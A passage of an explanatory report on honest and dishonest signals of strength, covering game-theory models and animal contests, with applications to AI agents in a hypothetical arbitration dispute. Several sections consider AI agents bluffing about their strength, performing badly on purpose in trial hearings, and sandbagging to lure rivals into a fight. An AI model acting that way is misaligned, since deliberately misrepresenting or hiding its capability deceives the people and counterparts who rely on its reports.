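Even under the best conditions, the signals did not fully separate high-quality players from low-quality ones. By the last rounds, over 90% of low-quality signallers used the low-intensity symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers used the high-intensity one. Some players also tried to be honest when it did not pay. When the high-intensity symbol cost everyone an extra 1,500 forints, more than the prize was worth, high-quality players still chose it more often than low-quality ones did. The researchers suggest this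 may be because players took turns in every role, which gave them a shared interest in honest signals, or because people have a general tendency to tell the truth. AI agents that always play one role might lack that shared interest, and they do not necessarily have the same tendency to tell the truth.

### Threats that invite attack

A signal can also stay honest because of how rivals respond to it. In a 1985 model, Magnus Enquist showed that even signals that take no effort to produce can be reliable if weak animals that claim to be strong end up fighting strong ones.

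Suppose half of all agents are strong and two agents compete for a prize worth 10. Each first announces that it is strong or weak. If only one claims to be strong, it takes the prize. If both claim to be weak, they split the prize, and if both claim to be strong, they fight. A weak agent that fights a strong one wins nothing and loses 6.

A weak agent that bluffs gains 5 when it meets a weak rival, because it takes the whole prize instead of half. When it meets a strong rival, it loses 6 in a fight that it would otherwise have avoided. On average the bluff is worth

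1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 6 = −0.5

so the weak agent does better by admitting that it is weak. The strong rival does not have to see through the bluff. It fights every agent that claims to be strong, provided that a fight between two strong agents is worth more to it than giving way.

This kind of honesty depends on how common strong agents are. If only a quarter of agents were strong, the same bluff would be worth 3/4 × 5 − 1/4 × 6 = 2.25, and weak agents would start bluffing. Honesty also fails if a bluffer can back out after a rival calls the bluff. In the data-centre dispute, a weak agent could threaten arbitration at little risk if it could still settle cheaply after its rival filed.

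Two strong agents have good reason to settle. But if agents that both claim to be strong always split the prize peacefully, a weak agent that bluffs will get half of it from a strong rival instead of losing a fight. As agents get better at avoiding fights, threats that are easy to make could therefore become less believable, unless agents have some other way to check a rival's strength.

Reputation could in theory provide a third source of honesty. Spence notes that signalling costs in his model take the place of a reputation for reliable signalling, which job seekers cannot build because they enter the market too rarely. An agent that deals with the same rivals many times has more to lose if it is caught bluffing. Suppose it gains 10 from a bluff today and has an even chance of being exposed. If exposure means it would lose 2 in each later dispute, because rivals would stop believing its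 true claims, the bluff is worthwhile only if the agent expects fewer than ten more disputes. This assumes that rivals can recognise the agent when they meet it again and that it cares about later disputes, neither of which is certain when operators can copy, rename or replace agents.

### Whether learning agents find honest signals

Agents may never reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied what happens when a sender and a receiver both learn using first-order methods. These methods repeatedly shift each player's strategy in the direction that would currently raise its payoff. They compared four such methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning technique, and ran each one 50 times from starting points near an equilibrium and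 50 times from random ones.

In small games whose only equilibrium was separating, all four methods reached it. A typical run from a random starting point took between 4 and 11 rounds, though a round of PPO involves much more computation than a round of the others. In a game modelled on Spence's, which has both a pooling and a separating equilibrium, every method always reached one or the other, depending on the starting point. Agents can therefore settle into pooling even when honest signals would also be stable.

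The paper's main theorem helps explain which honest equilibria are easy to learn. It concerns strict equilibria, in which each type of sender would do worse by switching signals and the receiver would do worse by changing its response. When all the agents' signals are in use, an equilibrium passes a standard test of local stability if and only if it is strict. Two families of learning methods are then guaranteed to reach it if they start close enough. The proof gives a distance within which this guarantee holds, and that distance grows with how much players would lose by deviating.

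In the worked example, a requirement of exactly 3.33 leaves the weak agent indifferent between faking and honesty, so the equilibrium is not strict. A requirement of 5 gives the weak agent a clear reason to be honest. This leaves the strong agent worse off, but learning agents would be more likely to stick to the equilibrium.

The paper also proves that average behaviour becomes honest from any starting point in games where each type prefers its truthful signal however the receiver responds, and so has no reason to bluff. This guarantee does not extend to the data-centre dispute, where a weak agent would claim to be strong if its rival would believe it.

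Partly honest signals were much harder to learn. Sahitaj and colleagues included a game whose only equilibrium is semi-separating, meaning that one type sometimes imitates the other. Three of the four methods never reached it, and most of their runs were still changing at the end. The fourth, which adds a look-ahead step, always reached it. In a larger version with four types, the fourth method was also the only one that worked, but it typically needed almost 10,000 steps from starting points near the equilibrium, compared with about 40 in the small game. From random starting points, it failed in 18% of runs.

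This matters because the earlier example, in which a display raises the chance that an agent is strong to 2/3, is an equilibrium of this kind. A rival could rely on that figure only if weak agents bluffed at a steady rate. If that rate keeps changing as they learn, a display that was good evidence of strength last month may no longer be.

These learners started with no knowledge of language and chose from a handful of signals and responses. Agents built on language models, however, begin with expectations from their training about what claims mean and who tends to make them. In a game with several equilibria, those expectations could influence whether the agents end up with honest signals or uninformative ones.

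### Computing power and solved problems as signals

For AI agents, a good signal of strength would be an act that strength itself makes easier. Spending computing power on a pointless calculation is a poor signal of skill, because an hour of computing has the same market price for a strong agent as for a weak one. It mostly shows how much the client can afford. It could even favour the weak agent, which loses less by wasting an hour if it had little useful work to do.

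Such a display could still help a rival judge the other side's budget, for example whether it can pay for fifty copies to prepare its case. Spence points out that a signal may become easier to send with more of one kind of ability but not with more of another. The same act can therefore be good evidence of an agent's resources without being evidence of its reasoning.

Solving hard problems comes closer to meeting the condition. Suppose a strong agent solves a certain kind of legal problem in half of its attempts and a weak agent in a tenth, and both can tell when they have succeeded. If each attempt costs $1, a solution costs the strong agent $2 on average and the weak agent $10. If being recognized as strong is worth $10, the strong agent can distinguish itself by spending about $2, a fifth of what it gains.

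That advantage shrinks if the weak agent can pay a stronger system to solve the problems. At a rental price of 2.5 per solution, the strong agent would have to spend 8 to stand out. At a price of 2, each solution would cost both agents the same, and observers couldn't use solved problems to tell them apart.

A weak agent that rents a stronger system for a display of strength misleads its rival only if it can't also use that system in the arbitration. If it can, it really is strong for the purposes of that dispute. But it might be able to afford a better model for an afternoon and not for months of hearings, or its client might refuse to send confidential files to an outside provider. A rival can guard against this by requiring the agent to work under the same conditions as in the arbitration, but the more the display resembles the arbitration, the less either side gains by avoiding it.

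## How contestants assess each other in stages

Agents that cannot trust each other's displays can still learn from the contest itself. Each round of a fight or dispute gives both sides evidence about who would win if it continued, so a side that finds it is weaker can leave early and avoid further losses. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) traces this idea to Geoff Parker, who argued in 1974 that animals' pushing matches and other non-dangerous behaviour evolve to show which contestant would win a serious fight.

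### How decisive strength is

Evidence about strength is worth more when the stronger side wins more reliably. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into chances of winning. In its ratio form, a side of strength a beats a side of strength b with probability

aᵐ ÷ (aᵐ + bᵐ)

The exponent m sets how sensitive the outcome is to strength. If the strengths are 1.2 and 1, the stronger side wins 55% of fights when m is 1 and 86% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

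Suppose an agent faces a rival that always fights, and does not know which of them is stronger. If winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10, fighting and walking away are both worth 0 on average. If the agent could find out which was stronger, it would fight only when it had the advantage, and this knowledge would be worth about 0.5 per contest when m is 1 and 3.6 when m is 10. Splitting a contest into many rounds also makes strength more decisive. An agent with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 82% chance of winning most of 101 rounds.

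*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares the ratio form with a form in which the outcome depends on the difference between the resources each side commits. If those resources are copies of an AI agent, the ratio form with m at 1 gives 12 copies a 55% chance of beating 10, and gives 120 copies the same chance of beating 100. In the difference form, with one of the sensitivity values that Hirshleifer plots, 12 copies beat 10 52% of the time, and 120 beat 100 69% of the time. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit open battlefields where both sides are fully informed, and the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. A rival that knew exactly how many copies it faced would therefore still need to know what kind of contest it was in to estimate its chance of winning.

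### Deciding before the fight

The simplest model of assessment adds a difference in size to the hawk-dove game. In that game, each contestant either escalates or displays, and a displaying contestant retreats if its rival escalates. If both display, each is equally likely to get the prize. If both escalate, they fight until one is injured. When contestants know nothing about each other and the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize, the stable strategy is to escalate with a probability equal to the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. If the prize is worth 10 and the loss from injury is 20, each contestant escalates half the time and gains 2.5 on average.

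Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that when both contestants can see which is larger, the larger one escalates and the smaller one retreats without a fight. Each contestant is the larger half the time, so the average gain doubles to 5. The smaller one should retreat if the cost of injury, as a fraction of the prize, exceeds its chance of winning divided by its rival's. For strengths of 1.2 and 1, that threshold is 0.83 when m, which sets how decisive strength is, equals 1, but only 0.16 when m is 10. The weaker side therefore gives way much more readily when strength is decisive.

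The opposite convention, in which the larger contestant always retreats, can also be stable, but only if injury is serious and size is a poor guide to who would win. Maynard Smith and Parker thought it unlikely in nature, partly because a population is more likely to arrive at the common-sense rule that the smaller contestant retreats. Still, an observer that sees one agent always give way to another cannot be certain that the agent giving way is weaker.

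They also considered contestants that make mistakes. In one case, large and small animals are equally common, large ones always beat small ones, and each animal misjudges its rival's relative size a third of the time. The stable strategy is still to escalate against rivals that look smaller and not against those that look larger, as long as the harm from an injury is between about a fifth of the prize's value and 18 times that value. With these mistakes, some fights occur because both animals think they are larger.

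Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished errors in reading a cue from weakness in the cue itself. If both animals can see exactly whose horns are longer, horn length can settle their disputes even if it is a poor predictor of who would win a fight. They will fight more often if they cannot read the cue reliably. A public ranking of AI models could work like horn length. Two agents that consult it will agree on who ranks higher and could settle on that basis, even though benchmark scores are poor predictors of who would win in arbitration.

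### Learning during the fight

In the war of attrition, each contestant learns only that the other has not yet left. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analyses contests in which two animals display at each other until one leaves and the other wins. Both incur losses that grow with the length of the contest. No fixed persistence time is stable, because a rival could persist slightly longer and win. The stable strategy is to quit at random, at a constant rate, so that the loss a contestant will accept follows an exponential distribution whose mean equals the value of the prize.

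With a prize of 10, about 63% of contestants would quit before spending 10. A contest ends when the less persistent side leaves. By then each side has spent 5 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. The model predicts that contests vary widely in length. Contestants should also display at constant intensity and not reveal how long they will stay, because a rival could outlast one it knew was about to leave.

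Later versions give each contestant its own reserve of energy or another resource. A contestant quits when it has used as much of its reserve as it is willing to. This is self-assessment, because each contestant needs to know only its own condition. The weaker one reaches its limit first, so the length of the fight depends mainly on the loser's strength.

The sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983, treats a fight as a series of measurements. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, a textbook supplement, explains that in each round, a contestant estimates its strength relative to its rival's, with some random error. It averages all its estimates so far and quits when the average falls below a threshold. The threshold starts low, because one bad round is weak evidence, and rises towards zero as the average becomes more reliable.

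Suppose the true difference in strength is 1 and the error in each round has a standard deviation of 2. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

| Rounds observed | Chance of identifying the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 16 | 98% |

If the true difference were only 0.5, reaching 98% would take 64 rounds. The game therefore predicts that well-matched rivals will fight longer, their fights will vary more in length, and the slightly weaker one will sometimes win. Fights are also shorter when each round is more tiring or dangerous, and longer when the prize is worth more.

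The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If an agent answers 16 questions on the one subject it has prepared, its average score will reflect its ability in that subject rather than its overall ability, and more questions on that subject will not correct the estimate.

An extension of the game explains why fights often escalate in steps. Contestants begin with a low-risk display. When they learn little more by repeating it, they move to riskier behavior that reveals more. Very unequal rivals stop early, while well-matched ones may escalate to dangerous fighting. Leimar and McNamara report that staged fights between cichlid fish broadly followed this pattern, although fights in some other species have no clear phases.

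In another version, the contestants can value the prize differently. The one that values it more has a lower giving-up line, so it persists longer. When information about strength becomes easier to get or more accurate, the two contestants' lines move closer together, and strength decides more of the contests. Better assessment could therefore reduce the advantage firms gain by making their agents stubborn.

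Maynard Smith and Parker give an example of how much punishment a contestant should accept while learning about its rival in rounds. The prize is worth 10, and losing each of the first five rounds reduces a contestant's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in turn. If the stronger animal wins every round, a contestant should leave as soon as it loses the first. If the stronger animal wins 90% of rounds, a contestant should stay until it loses the second, and at 70%, the third. When the rivals are evenly matched, the rounds give no information about who is stronger, and the stable outcome is a mixture in which 28% leave after losing the first round and 72% continue for four rounds.

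In Robert Payne's cumulative assessment model, from *Gradually escalating fights and displays* (1998), a contestant quits when the energy it has spent plus the damage its rival has inflicted reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 20 and the contestant spends 1 unit of energy per round. It lasts 10 rounds if the rival inflicts 1 unit of damage per round, and 5 rounds if the rival inflicts 3. The contestant quits sooner against a stronger rival without estimating the rival's strength or comparing it with its own.

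### Why short fights do not prove assessment

Taylor and Elwood (2003) showed in *The mismeasure of animal contests* that self-assessment, as well as mutual assessment, can make fights between unequal rivals shorter. For years, biologists who found this pattern had taken it as evidence of mutual assessment, since a large difference is easier to detect.

Fights between unequal rivals can be shorter even if neither assesses the other, because the weaker rival in an unequal pair tends to be weak. Suppose that strength runs from 1 to 10 and each contestant fights for as many rounds as its own strength. A fight between a 2 and a 9 ends after two rounds, and one between an 8 and a 9 ends after eight. If rivals differ by 7, the weaker must have a strength of 1, 2 or 3, so those fights last two rounds on average if each possible pair is equally common. If they differ by 1, the weaker can have any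 strength from 1 to 9, and the average is five rounds.

Taylor and Elwood proposed examining how the length of a fight varies with the strength of the winner and of the loser separately. A contestant of strength 3 that ignores its rival will last as long against a 10 as against a 4, while one that compares itself with its rival should give up sooner against the 10. But Briffa and Elwood (2009) pointed out in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* that it would also give up sooner against the 10 under cumulative assessment, because the 10 would hurt it more.

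| Model | Stronger losers | Stronger winners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment of energy | Longer fights | Slightly longer fights, because strong winners can have strong losers |
| Sequential assessment | Longer fights | Shorter fights |
| Cumulative assessment | Longer fights | Shorter fights |

Researchers can tell sequential assessment from cumulative assessment only by looking at what happens within a fight. Sequential assessment predicts constant intensity within each phase and escalation between phases, while cumulative assessment allows intensity to rise or fall within a phase. Animals that appear to be assessing each other may not be. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes orb-weaving spiders that stop grappling and stretch out their front legs as if to compare them, yet the winner's size is unrelated to how long they fight.

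Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined 80 measurements from 36 species. Species with high-cost contests consistently fitted self-assessment, while those with low-cost contests showed no consistent rule. One might have expected the reverse, with animals assessing their rivals most carefully when fighting is most costly. The researchers suggest that losing a high-cost contest may reduce an animal's chance to reproduce so much that it has to fight whatever its rival is like. This explanation is tentative because they had to infer costs from behaviour such as the use of weapons.

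Anyone using records of disputes between AI agents to work out whether the agents assess each other would face the same problem. An agent that quickly drops a case against a much stronger rival may have recognised that it was outmatched, or it may have exhausted a small budget. Researchers can separate these explanations more easily in software than in animals, by running the same agent with the same budget against rivals of different strengths. To rule out cumulative assessment, they could also hold constant the losses each rival inflicts and change only what the agent can observe about the rival.

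### Displays, contact and fighting

None of these models explains how large a display should become. Maynard Smith and Parker took a first step by imagining a mutant that looks one size larger than it is. If others cannot detect the bluff and the mutant acts according to its real size, it never ends up in an escalated fight and always does better than its honest neighbours. If it acts as though it were larger, it gains only under some conditions. Maynard Smith and Parker expected animals to evolve ways of detecting bluffs, but found that bluffing could survive even when detection was possible, especially if fights risked serious injury.

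*The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) models how displays evolve alongside the willingness to fight. Two males compete for a mate in up to three stages: display from a distance, low-intensity physical contact, and a fight. They move to the next stage only if both choose to escalate. If one yields, the other wins, and if both yield, they share the prize. Contact reduces each male's fitness by a fixed amount, and the loser of a fight loses more.

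Each male has a body size B and a signal of size S, and his perceived fighting ability is (1 + S) × B. His actual ability equals his perceived ability if the signal is honest, like a horn he can fight with, but is only B if the signal is dishonest, like raised fur. The males respond to perceived ability at the display stage. During contact, they respond to actual ability and judge it more precisely.

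The escalation rule resembles the contest success function. A male of ability F facing a rival of ability R chooses to escalate with probability

h × Fᵈ ÷ (h × Fᵈ + Rᵈ)

Here h is a male's general readiness to escalate, which evolves, and d is how strongly the difference in ability affects his decision. Suppose two males have equal bodies, but one has a signal of 0.5 and the other has none. With h at 1 and the model's standard values of d, the male with the signal escalates from display to contact 55% of the time and his rival 45%. If the signal is honest, these rates become 60% and 40% at the contact stage, and the male with the signal would win 60% of fights. If it is dishonest, each male escalates 50% of the time at the contact stage and would win half the fights. The rule also uses a male's own perceived ability at the display stage, so a bluffer's display makes him readier to escalate,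 like the mutant that behaves as though it were larger.

Honest and dishonest signals both evolved well beyond the size that would be best without competition. Honest signals grew larger because they help in fights as well as in displays. But males' readiness to escalate hardly differed between honest and dishonest populations. Dashtbali and colleagues explain that it depends mainly on what males stand to gain or lose at each stage, which is the same in their model whether signals are honest or not.

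When losing a fight did little harm, every pair that reached contact went on to fight, so increasing the harm made males avoid contact. Once losing was harmful enough, more pairs stopped after contact. This made contact a safer way to learn who was stronger, so males entered it more readily. The overall chance of a fight fell as the harm increased.

When males could judge perceived ability more precisely at the display stage, both honest and dishonest signals grew, because a larger signal was more likely to influence the opponent. More precise judgment of actual ability during contact also increased honest signals, but slightly reduced dishonest ones. For AI agents, this suggests that closer attention to polished work samples could encourage more polishing, whereas closer attention to live performance would not.

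These results depend on strong assumptions. Males cannot distinguish body size from signal size, so they cannot ignore a dishonest signal without also ignoring useful information about size. The model treats honest and dishonest signals as equally burdensome, although a bluff may often be less so. It also fixes in advance whether signals are honest, so it cannot show how often animals would choose to bluff.

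### Trials of strength between software agents

For software agents, a limited trial would correspond to the contact stage. The two agents in the data-centre dispute could argue invented cases before a model of the arbitrator. Each mock hearing would cost far less than arbitration, and the agents could stop once the result was clear.

The trial would not have to make them agree completely. In the earlier example, the two sides' estimates differed by 0.3, more than their combined costs of 0.2. Suppose each side trusts its initial estimate as much as it would trust the results of 10 hearings. After n mock hearings that both observe, the gap is

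0.3 × 10 ÷ (10 + n)

whoever wins them. Six hearings would bring it below 0.2 and make a settlement possible. If arbitration cost each side only 0.01, they would need more than 140. Cheap conflict therefore requires more thorough trials, though software agents may be able to run them quickly.

This calculation assumes that both sides regard the hearings as a fair sample. An agent that argued badly on purpose would know that the results understated its strength, and more hearings would only make its rival more confident in the wrong estimate. An agent could also use one copy of itself for sparring and fifty in the arbitration. Practice may matter too, since *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* proposes that animals may need several contests to become good at judging their strength relative to a rival's. Simulated sparring could give AI agents that experience without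 real disputes.

A trial contest can also expose an agent's secret methods, such as a decisive legal argument. In computer security, the agent may also lose the ability it demonstrates, because breaking into a rival's system shows the rival which weakness to repair. Agents that depend on secrets would therefore have the most reason to refuse a trial, and a rival could mistake their refusal for weakness. The contestants could instead compete on unrelated cases, though these would not test the secret advantage, or ask a neutral party to run the trial and report only the score.

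Probing a rival's defences carries a further risk, because a harmless test can look exactly like the start of an attack. Suppose that one probe in ten begins a real attack. The defender loses 50 if it ignores a real attack, 4 if it retaliates against a harmless probe, and nothing otherwise. It then loses 5 on average by ignoring a probe and 3.6 by retaliating, so it should retaliate every time, even though nine probes in ten are harmless.

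The agents could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on when a probe will happen, which systems it may touch and when it must stop. But a defender that knows the date can strengthen its defences just for that day, and an attacker can use an agreed test as cover for a real attack. In Dashtbali and colleagues' model, contact begins only when both males choose it. An agent that probes without permission takes that choice away from its rival, which may respond as if the fight has already begun.

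## Honest signals and bluffs among animals

An animal that doubts a rival's display can usually check it only by fighting. Since the late 1970s, biologists have played recorded croaks to toads, painted wasps' faces and measured crabs' grip strength to find out which displays rivals believe and what happens to animals whose displays are false.

### Roars, croaks and painted faces

A male common toad clasps a female's back while he waits to mate, and other males try to push him off. In 1978 Nick Davies and Tim Halliday silenced clasping males with a rubber band through the mouth and played recorded croaks when a medium-sized rival approached. Rivals attacked less when they heard the deep croak of a large male. But they attacked small defenders more than large ones whichever croak they heard, so they must also have used other evidence, perhaps the force of the defender's kick.

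The pitch of a frog's call is only a moderately good guide to the frog's size. *Size-Related Variation in the Advertisement Call of Rana clamitans* (Ramer, Jenssen and Hurst, 1983) reports a correlation of −0.69 between body length and the main pitch of the call in recordings of 99 male green frogs. Pitch therefore accounts for about half the variation in length (0.69² = 0.48), and a listener would often misjudge which of two similar males was larger. Frogs can also adjust their pitch a little, and Mark Bee and colleagues reported in 2000 that male green frogs lower it when defending a territory, which may make them sound larger than they are.

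Red deer stags roar at each other before deciding whether to fight over females. On the Scottish island of Rum, Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon (1979) found that stags that roared faster were better fighters, and that stags roared more in response to recorded roars. They suggested that roaring is hard to fake because it is tiring and uses some of the same muscles as fighting. Reby, McComb and colleagues later altered the resonances of recorded roars to imitate callers of different sizes (*Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*). Stags were more attentive to callers that sounded larger and replied to them with more roars.

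Stags also exaggerate. A roaring stag pulls his larynx down towards his chest, which lengthens his vocal tract and makes him sound bigger. He can pull it only so far, so if every stag lowers his larynx as far as he can, larger stags still sound larger.

A paper wasp's facial markings have no such physical link to its strength. In *Polistes dominulus*, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale (2004) found that black facial markings strongly predict body size and dominance, although a little more black pigment should be almost no burden to a wasp. They altered the markings of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward unaltered losers. Penn and Számadó, in *The Handicap Principle*, count such punishment as an explanation for honesty that does not depend on handicaps.

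Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo showed in 2010 that wasps punish rivals whose faces don't match their behaviour, so a weak wasp that both looked and acted strong might escape punishment. The badge may work only in some places. Jonathan Green and Jeremy Field (2011) found no evidence that the same species uses it to signal status in southern Spain.

### Mantis shrimps that threaten when they cannot fight

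Mantis shrimps defend their cavities with clubbed limbs that can smash a crab's shell. After moulting, they are soft for four to ten days and cannot hurt a hard-shelled intruder. In 1983 Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell let mantis shrimps settle in a cavity and then introduced a hard-shelled intruder. According to Mykietiak's (2010) summary in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, newly moulted residents spread their clubs as a threat in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19, because they tended to attack instead. If an intruder called the bluff, the soft resident always fled.

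These figures imply that a threat is evidence of weakness. If one resident in ten is soft, then out of 1,000 residents, about 88 soft ones and 189 hard ones would threaten. Seeing a threat would raise the chance that a resident is soft from 10% to 32%. The intruder may still be wise to leave, since about two threats in three would come from residents that can break its shell.

In a 1990 paper, Eldridge Adams and Caldwell studied this bluff further in *Gonodactylus bredini*. A University of Rochester article reports that Adams watched hundreds of confrontations and that soft animals' threats often drove opponents off, even though a soft animal would easily have died in a fight. Many biologists had thought that so much bluffing would make rivals ignore all threats. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons modelled the contests as a game and found that threats could keep working even when some animals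 bluffed successfully. In nature, both the strongest and the weakest mantis shrimps threaten.

Mantis shrimps also remember earlier opponents. In laboratory tests reported in *Individual recognition and suppression of aggression against former mates in Gonodactylus bredini*, intruders recognised them by smell and used their experience to decide whether to fight. This ought to protect them from bluffs by strangers, but a resident that wins a fight while its shell is hard could still bluff the same rival away after moulting. Caldwell's 1986 chapter on the subject is titled "The deceptive use of reputation by stomatopods" (stomatopods is the formal name for mantis shrimps).

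### Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which can make up 40% of his body mass. He waves it at females and fights other males with it. If he loses it, he grows a new one that looks much the same but is lighter, more slender and permanently weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues described this as dishonest signalling in 2000, after finding regrown claws on up to 44% of males in the species *Uca annulipes*.

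In another species, *Uca mjoebergi*, *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success* (Reaney, Milner and colleagues, 2008) reports regrown claws on 20 of 269 males (7.4%). The share was 3.9% among small males and 10.7% among large ones, perhaps because larger crabs are older and have had more time to lose a claw.

Rivals did not seem to tell regrown claws from original ones. In half an hour, males without burrows challenged 36% of residents with regrown claws and 31% of those with original claws, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in 20 of 27 pairs of similar-sized neighbours, the male with the regrown claw was the first to lose or leave his burrow. When the researchers released 44 males of each kind away from home, 30 with original claws took a new burrow from another male, compared with 18 with regrown claws. The other 26 males with regrown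 claws evicted a female or found an empty burrow. Like the successful bluffer in Maynard Smith and Parker's model, these males looked strong but acted according to their real strength.

Bluffing may not have helped them reproduce. Reaney and colleagues saw 33 males win a mate, and none had a regrown claw. They attribute this to the poorer burrows of males with regrown claws. They report the shortfall as statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than the results on burrows. If 7.4% of males had regrown claws and females chose at random, 33 matings would include none of those males about 8% of the time.

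Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured the same species' grip. Original claws gripped harder than regrown ones. Among males of the same body size, a larger original claw also predicted a stronger grip, but the size of a regrown claw did not. The researchers then recorded which male won when two touched claws.

| Resident's claw | Challenger's claw | Fights the resident won |
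|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

A regrown claw made male fiddler crabs less likely to win when they were residents defending a burrow, but not when they were challengers. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest that this is because a challenger can choose whom to fight. Crabs usually pick rivals with claws about the size of their own, and a male with a regrown claw tends to have a larger body than other males with claws that size. He is therefore likely to be bigger than the rival he picks. A resident has to face any challenger, including those he would have avoided. Residents with regrown claws still won most of their fights, because residents generally have an advantage.

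A challenger with an original claw won 6% of fights against residents with original claws and 29% against those with regrown claws, so he would gain by telling them apart. He would find one of these easier opponents in about one burrow in fourteen if 7.4% of residents had regrown claws, and in almost every second burrow if 44% did. Regrown claws can be that common in Backwell's species, but even there crabs do not seem able to tell the claws apart by sight, so rarity cannot fully explain why the bluff works.

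Some crabs cannot see whether a rival's claw is regrown, so they test it by fighting. Asian Scientist's *Fiddler Crabs Call Each Other's Bluff During Fights* describes a 2016 study by Muramatsu and Koga, in which males with original claws persisted even against larger opponents. They fought as if the opponent's claw were regrown, and opponents with regrown claws would retreat. IFLScience reports that males with original claws won 42.9% of observed fights against rivals with larger regrown claws.

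### Crayfish with large, weak claws

Male slender crayfish, an Australian freshwater species, can mislead their rivals even without an injury or a moult. For *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Crayfish*, Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007) put 32 males through a tournament and measured their claws. Males with larger claws were more dominant, but grip strength made no difference to dominance. In ten bouts where males with similar-sized claws fought physically, the winners had the stronger grip.

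Male claw muscle produced only about half as much force per unit of cross-section as female muscle, so males seem to favor claw size over strength. Wilson and colleagues note that, besides serving as a display, large claws could help a male push his rival or make himself harder to grab.

Nobody can say what share of these crayfish are bluffing, because the grip of a large claw ranges continuously from weak to strong, with no clear line between honest and dishonest animals. *Social control of unreliable signals of strength* reports that in another Australian crayfish, *Cherax destructor*, the standard deviation of grip strength was about 45% of the average in both sexes. Claws of the same size could differ greatly in force.

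Male and female *Cherax destructor* dealt with this uncertainty differently. The researchers tested 43 males and 36 females against four opponents each. Males settled more disputes by fighting than by display, and those with a strong grip for their claw size tended to be more dominant. Females relied less on fighting, and a weak grip did not reduce their dominance. The researchers had expected both sexes to test each other enough to stop weak animals from benefiting from large claws.

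Even among males, the correlation between dominance and extra grip was only 0.35, so fighting only partly corrected the misleading signal. The sexes may also differ in ways unrelated to testing. Still, this pattern would be expected if animals benefit less from bluffing when their rivals are more willing to fight.

Wilson and colleagues observe that nearly all reported cases of dishonest signals of strength come from crustaceans. A crustacean's shell hides its muscle, so a rival can see how large a claw is but can feel how strong it is only by making contact. Bluffing may be less common in animals whose strength is easier to see. Researchers may also find it more easily in crustaceans, because they can measure claw strength by getting a crab or crayfish to pinch a force gauge.

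### Whether animals assess their rivals

The evidence that animals keep assessing each other once a fight begins is weak, which is surprising if they respond to each other's displays. The meta-analysis *All by Myself?* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) found stronger support for self-assessment, in which an animal judges only its own condition, than for mutual assessment.

Other work complicates this conclusion. In their 2025 analysis, Massote, Palaoro and colleagues found consistent self-assessment only in species whose contests are costly. In 2019 Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa argued that assigning each species a single method is too simple, because individuals may differ and an animal may switch methods during a fight. Patrick Green and Sheila Patek (2018) combined several tests on the mantis shrimp that Adams had studied, now called *Neogonodactylus bredini*, and concluded that it does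 use mutual assessment.

Studies of fights may also miss assessment that happened earlier. *Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ* notes that male slender crayfish fight physically only when their claws are closely matched. By then, the males have compared claws and the badly matched ones have left. Suppose animals had strengths from 1 to 10 and fought only if they differed by 1 or less. An animal of strength 3 would never fight a 9, so records of fights could not show whether it would give up sooner against a 9 than against a 4. A researcher who looked only at those records might wrongly conclude that the animals did not assess their rivals.

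Experiments that change only the rival's display avoid this problem. In *Biomimetic robots reveal flexible adjustment of sexual signalling in a wild invertebrate*, researchers placed a robotic crab among wild fiddler crabs and varied its claw size and waving. Males were more likely to stay above ground when the robot waved, especially if its claw was small. Those that entered their burrows came out sooner when the robot's claw was small. Males also kept up their own displays for longer when the robot waved fast. They were competing for females rather than fighting, but their responses show that males notice both the size of a rival's claw and how he waves it.

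The evidence as a whole suggests that many animals assess a rival when deciding whether to fight, and that some rely mainly on their own condition once the fight begins. Similarly, an AI agent might use a rival's record to decide whether to go to arbitration, then continue until it had spent its client's budget, whatever it learned about the rival during the arbitration.

### Why there is little evidence of hidden strength

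Clear examples of animals pretending to be weaker than they are seem scarce. Looking weak can be dangerous. The Australasian swamphen has a fleshy shield on its forehead that signals dominance. When Cody Dey and colleagues made some birds' shields look smaller, other swamphens were more aggressive towards them, and their real shields then shrank.

Some male animals avoid aggression by passing as females. In 2012 Culum Brown and colleagues described male mourning cuttlefish that show courtship colours to a female on one side of the body while showing a female's pattern to a rival on the other. This resembles sandbagging, but the male hides that he is a competitor at all rather than understating his strength. He also does it to avoid a fight, while a sandbagging AI agent might want to lure its rival into one.

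A regrown claw exaggerates a fiddler crab's grip but understates his body size, so it can make him look weaker in that second respect. If Lailvaux and colleagues are right about how challengers choose their opponents, he benefits from both errors. But he does not choose to look smaller, and a crab with a large body for his claw size is not necessarily the better fighter.

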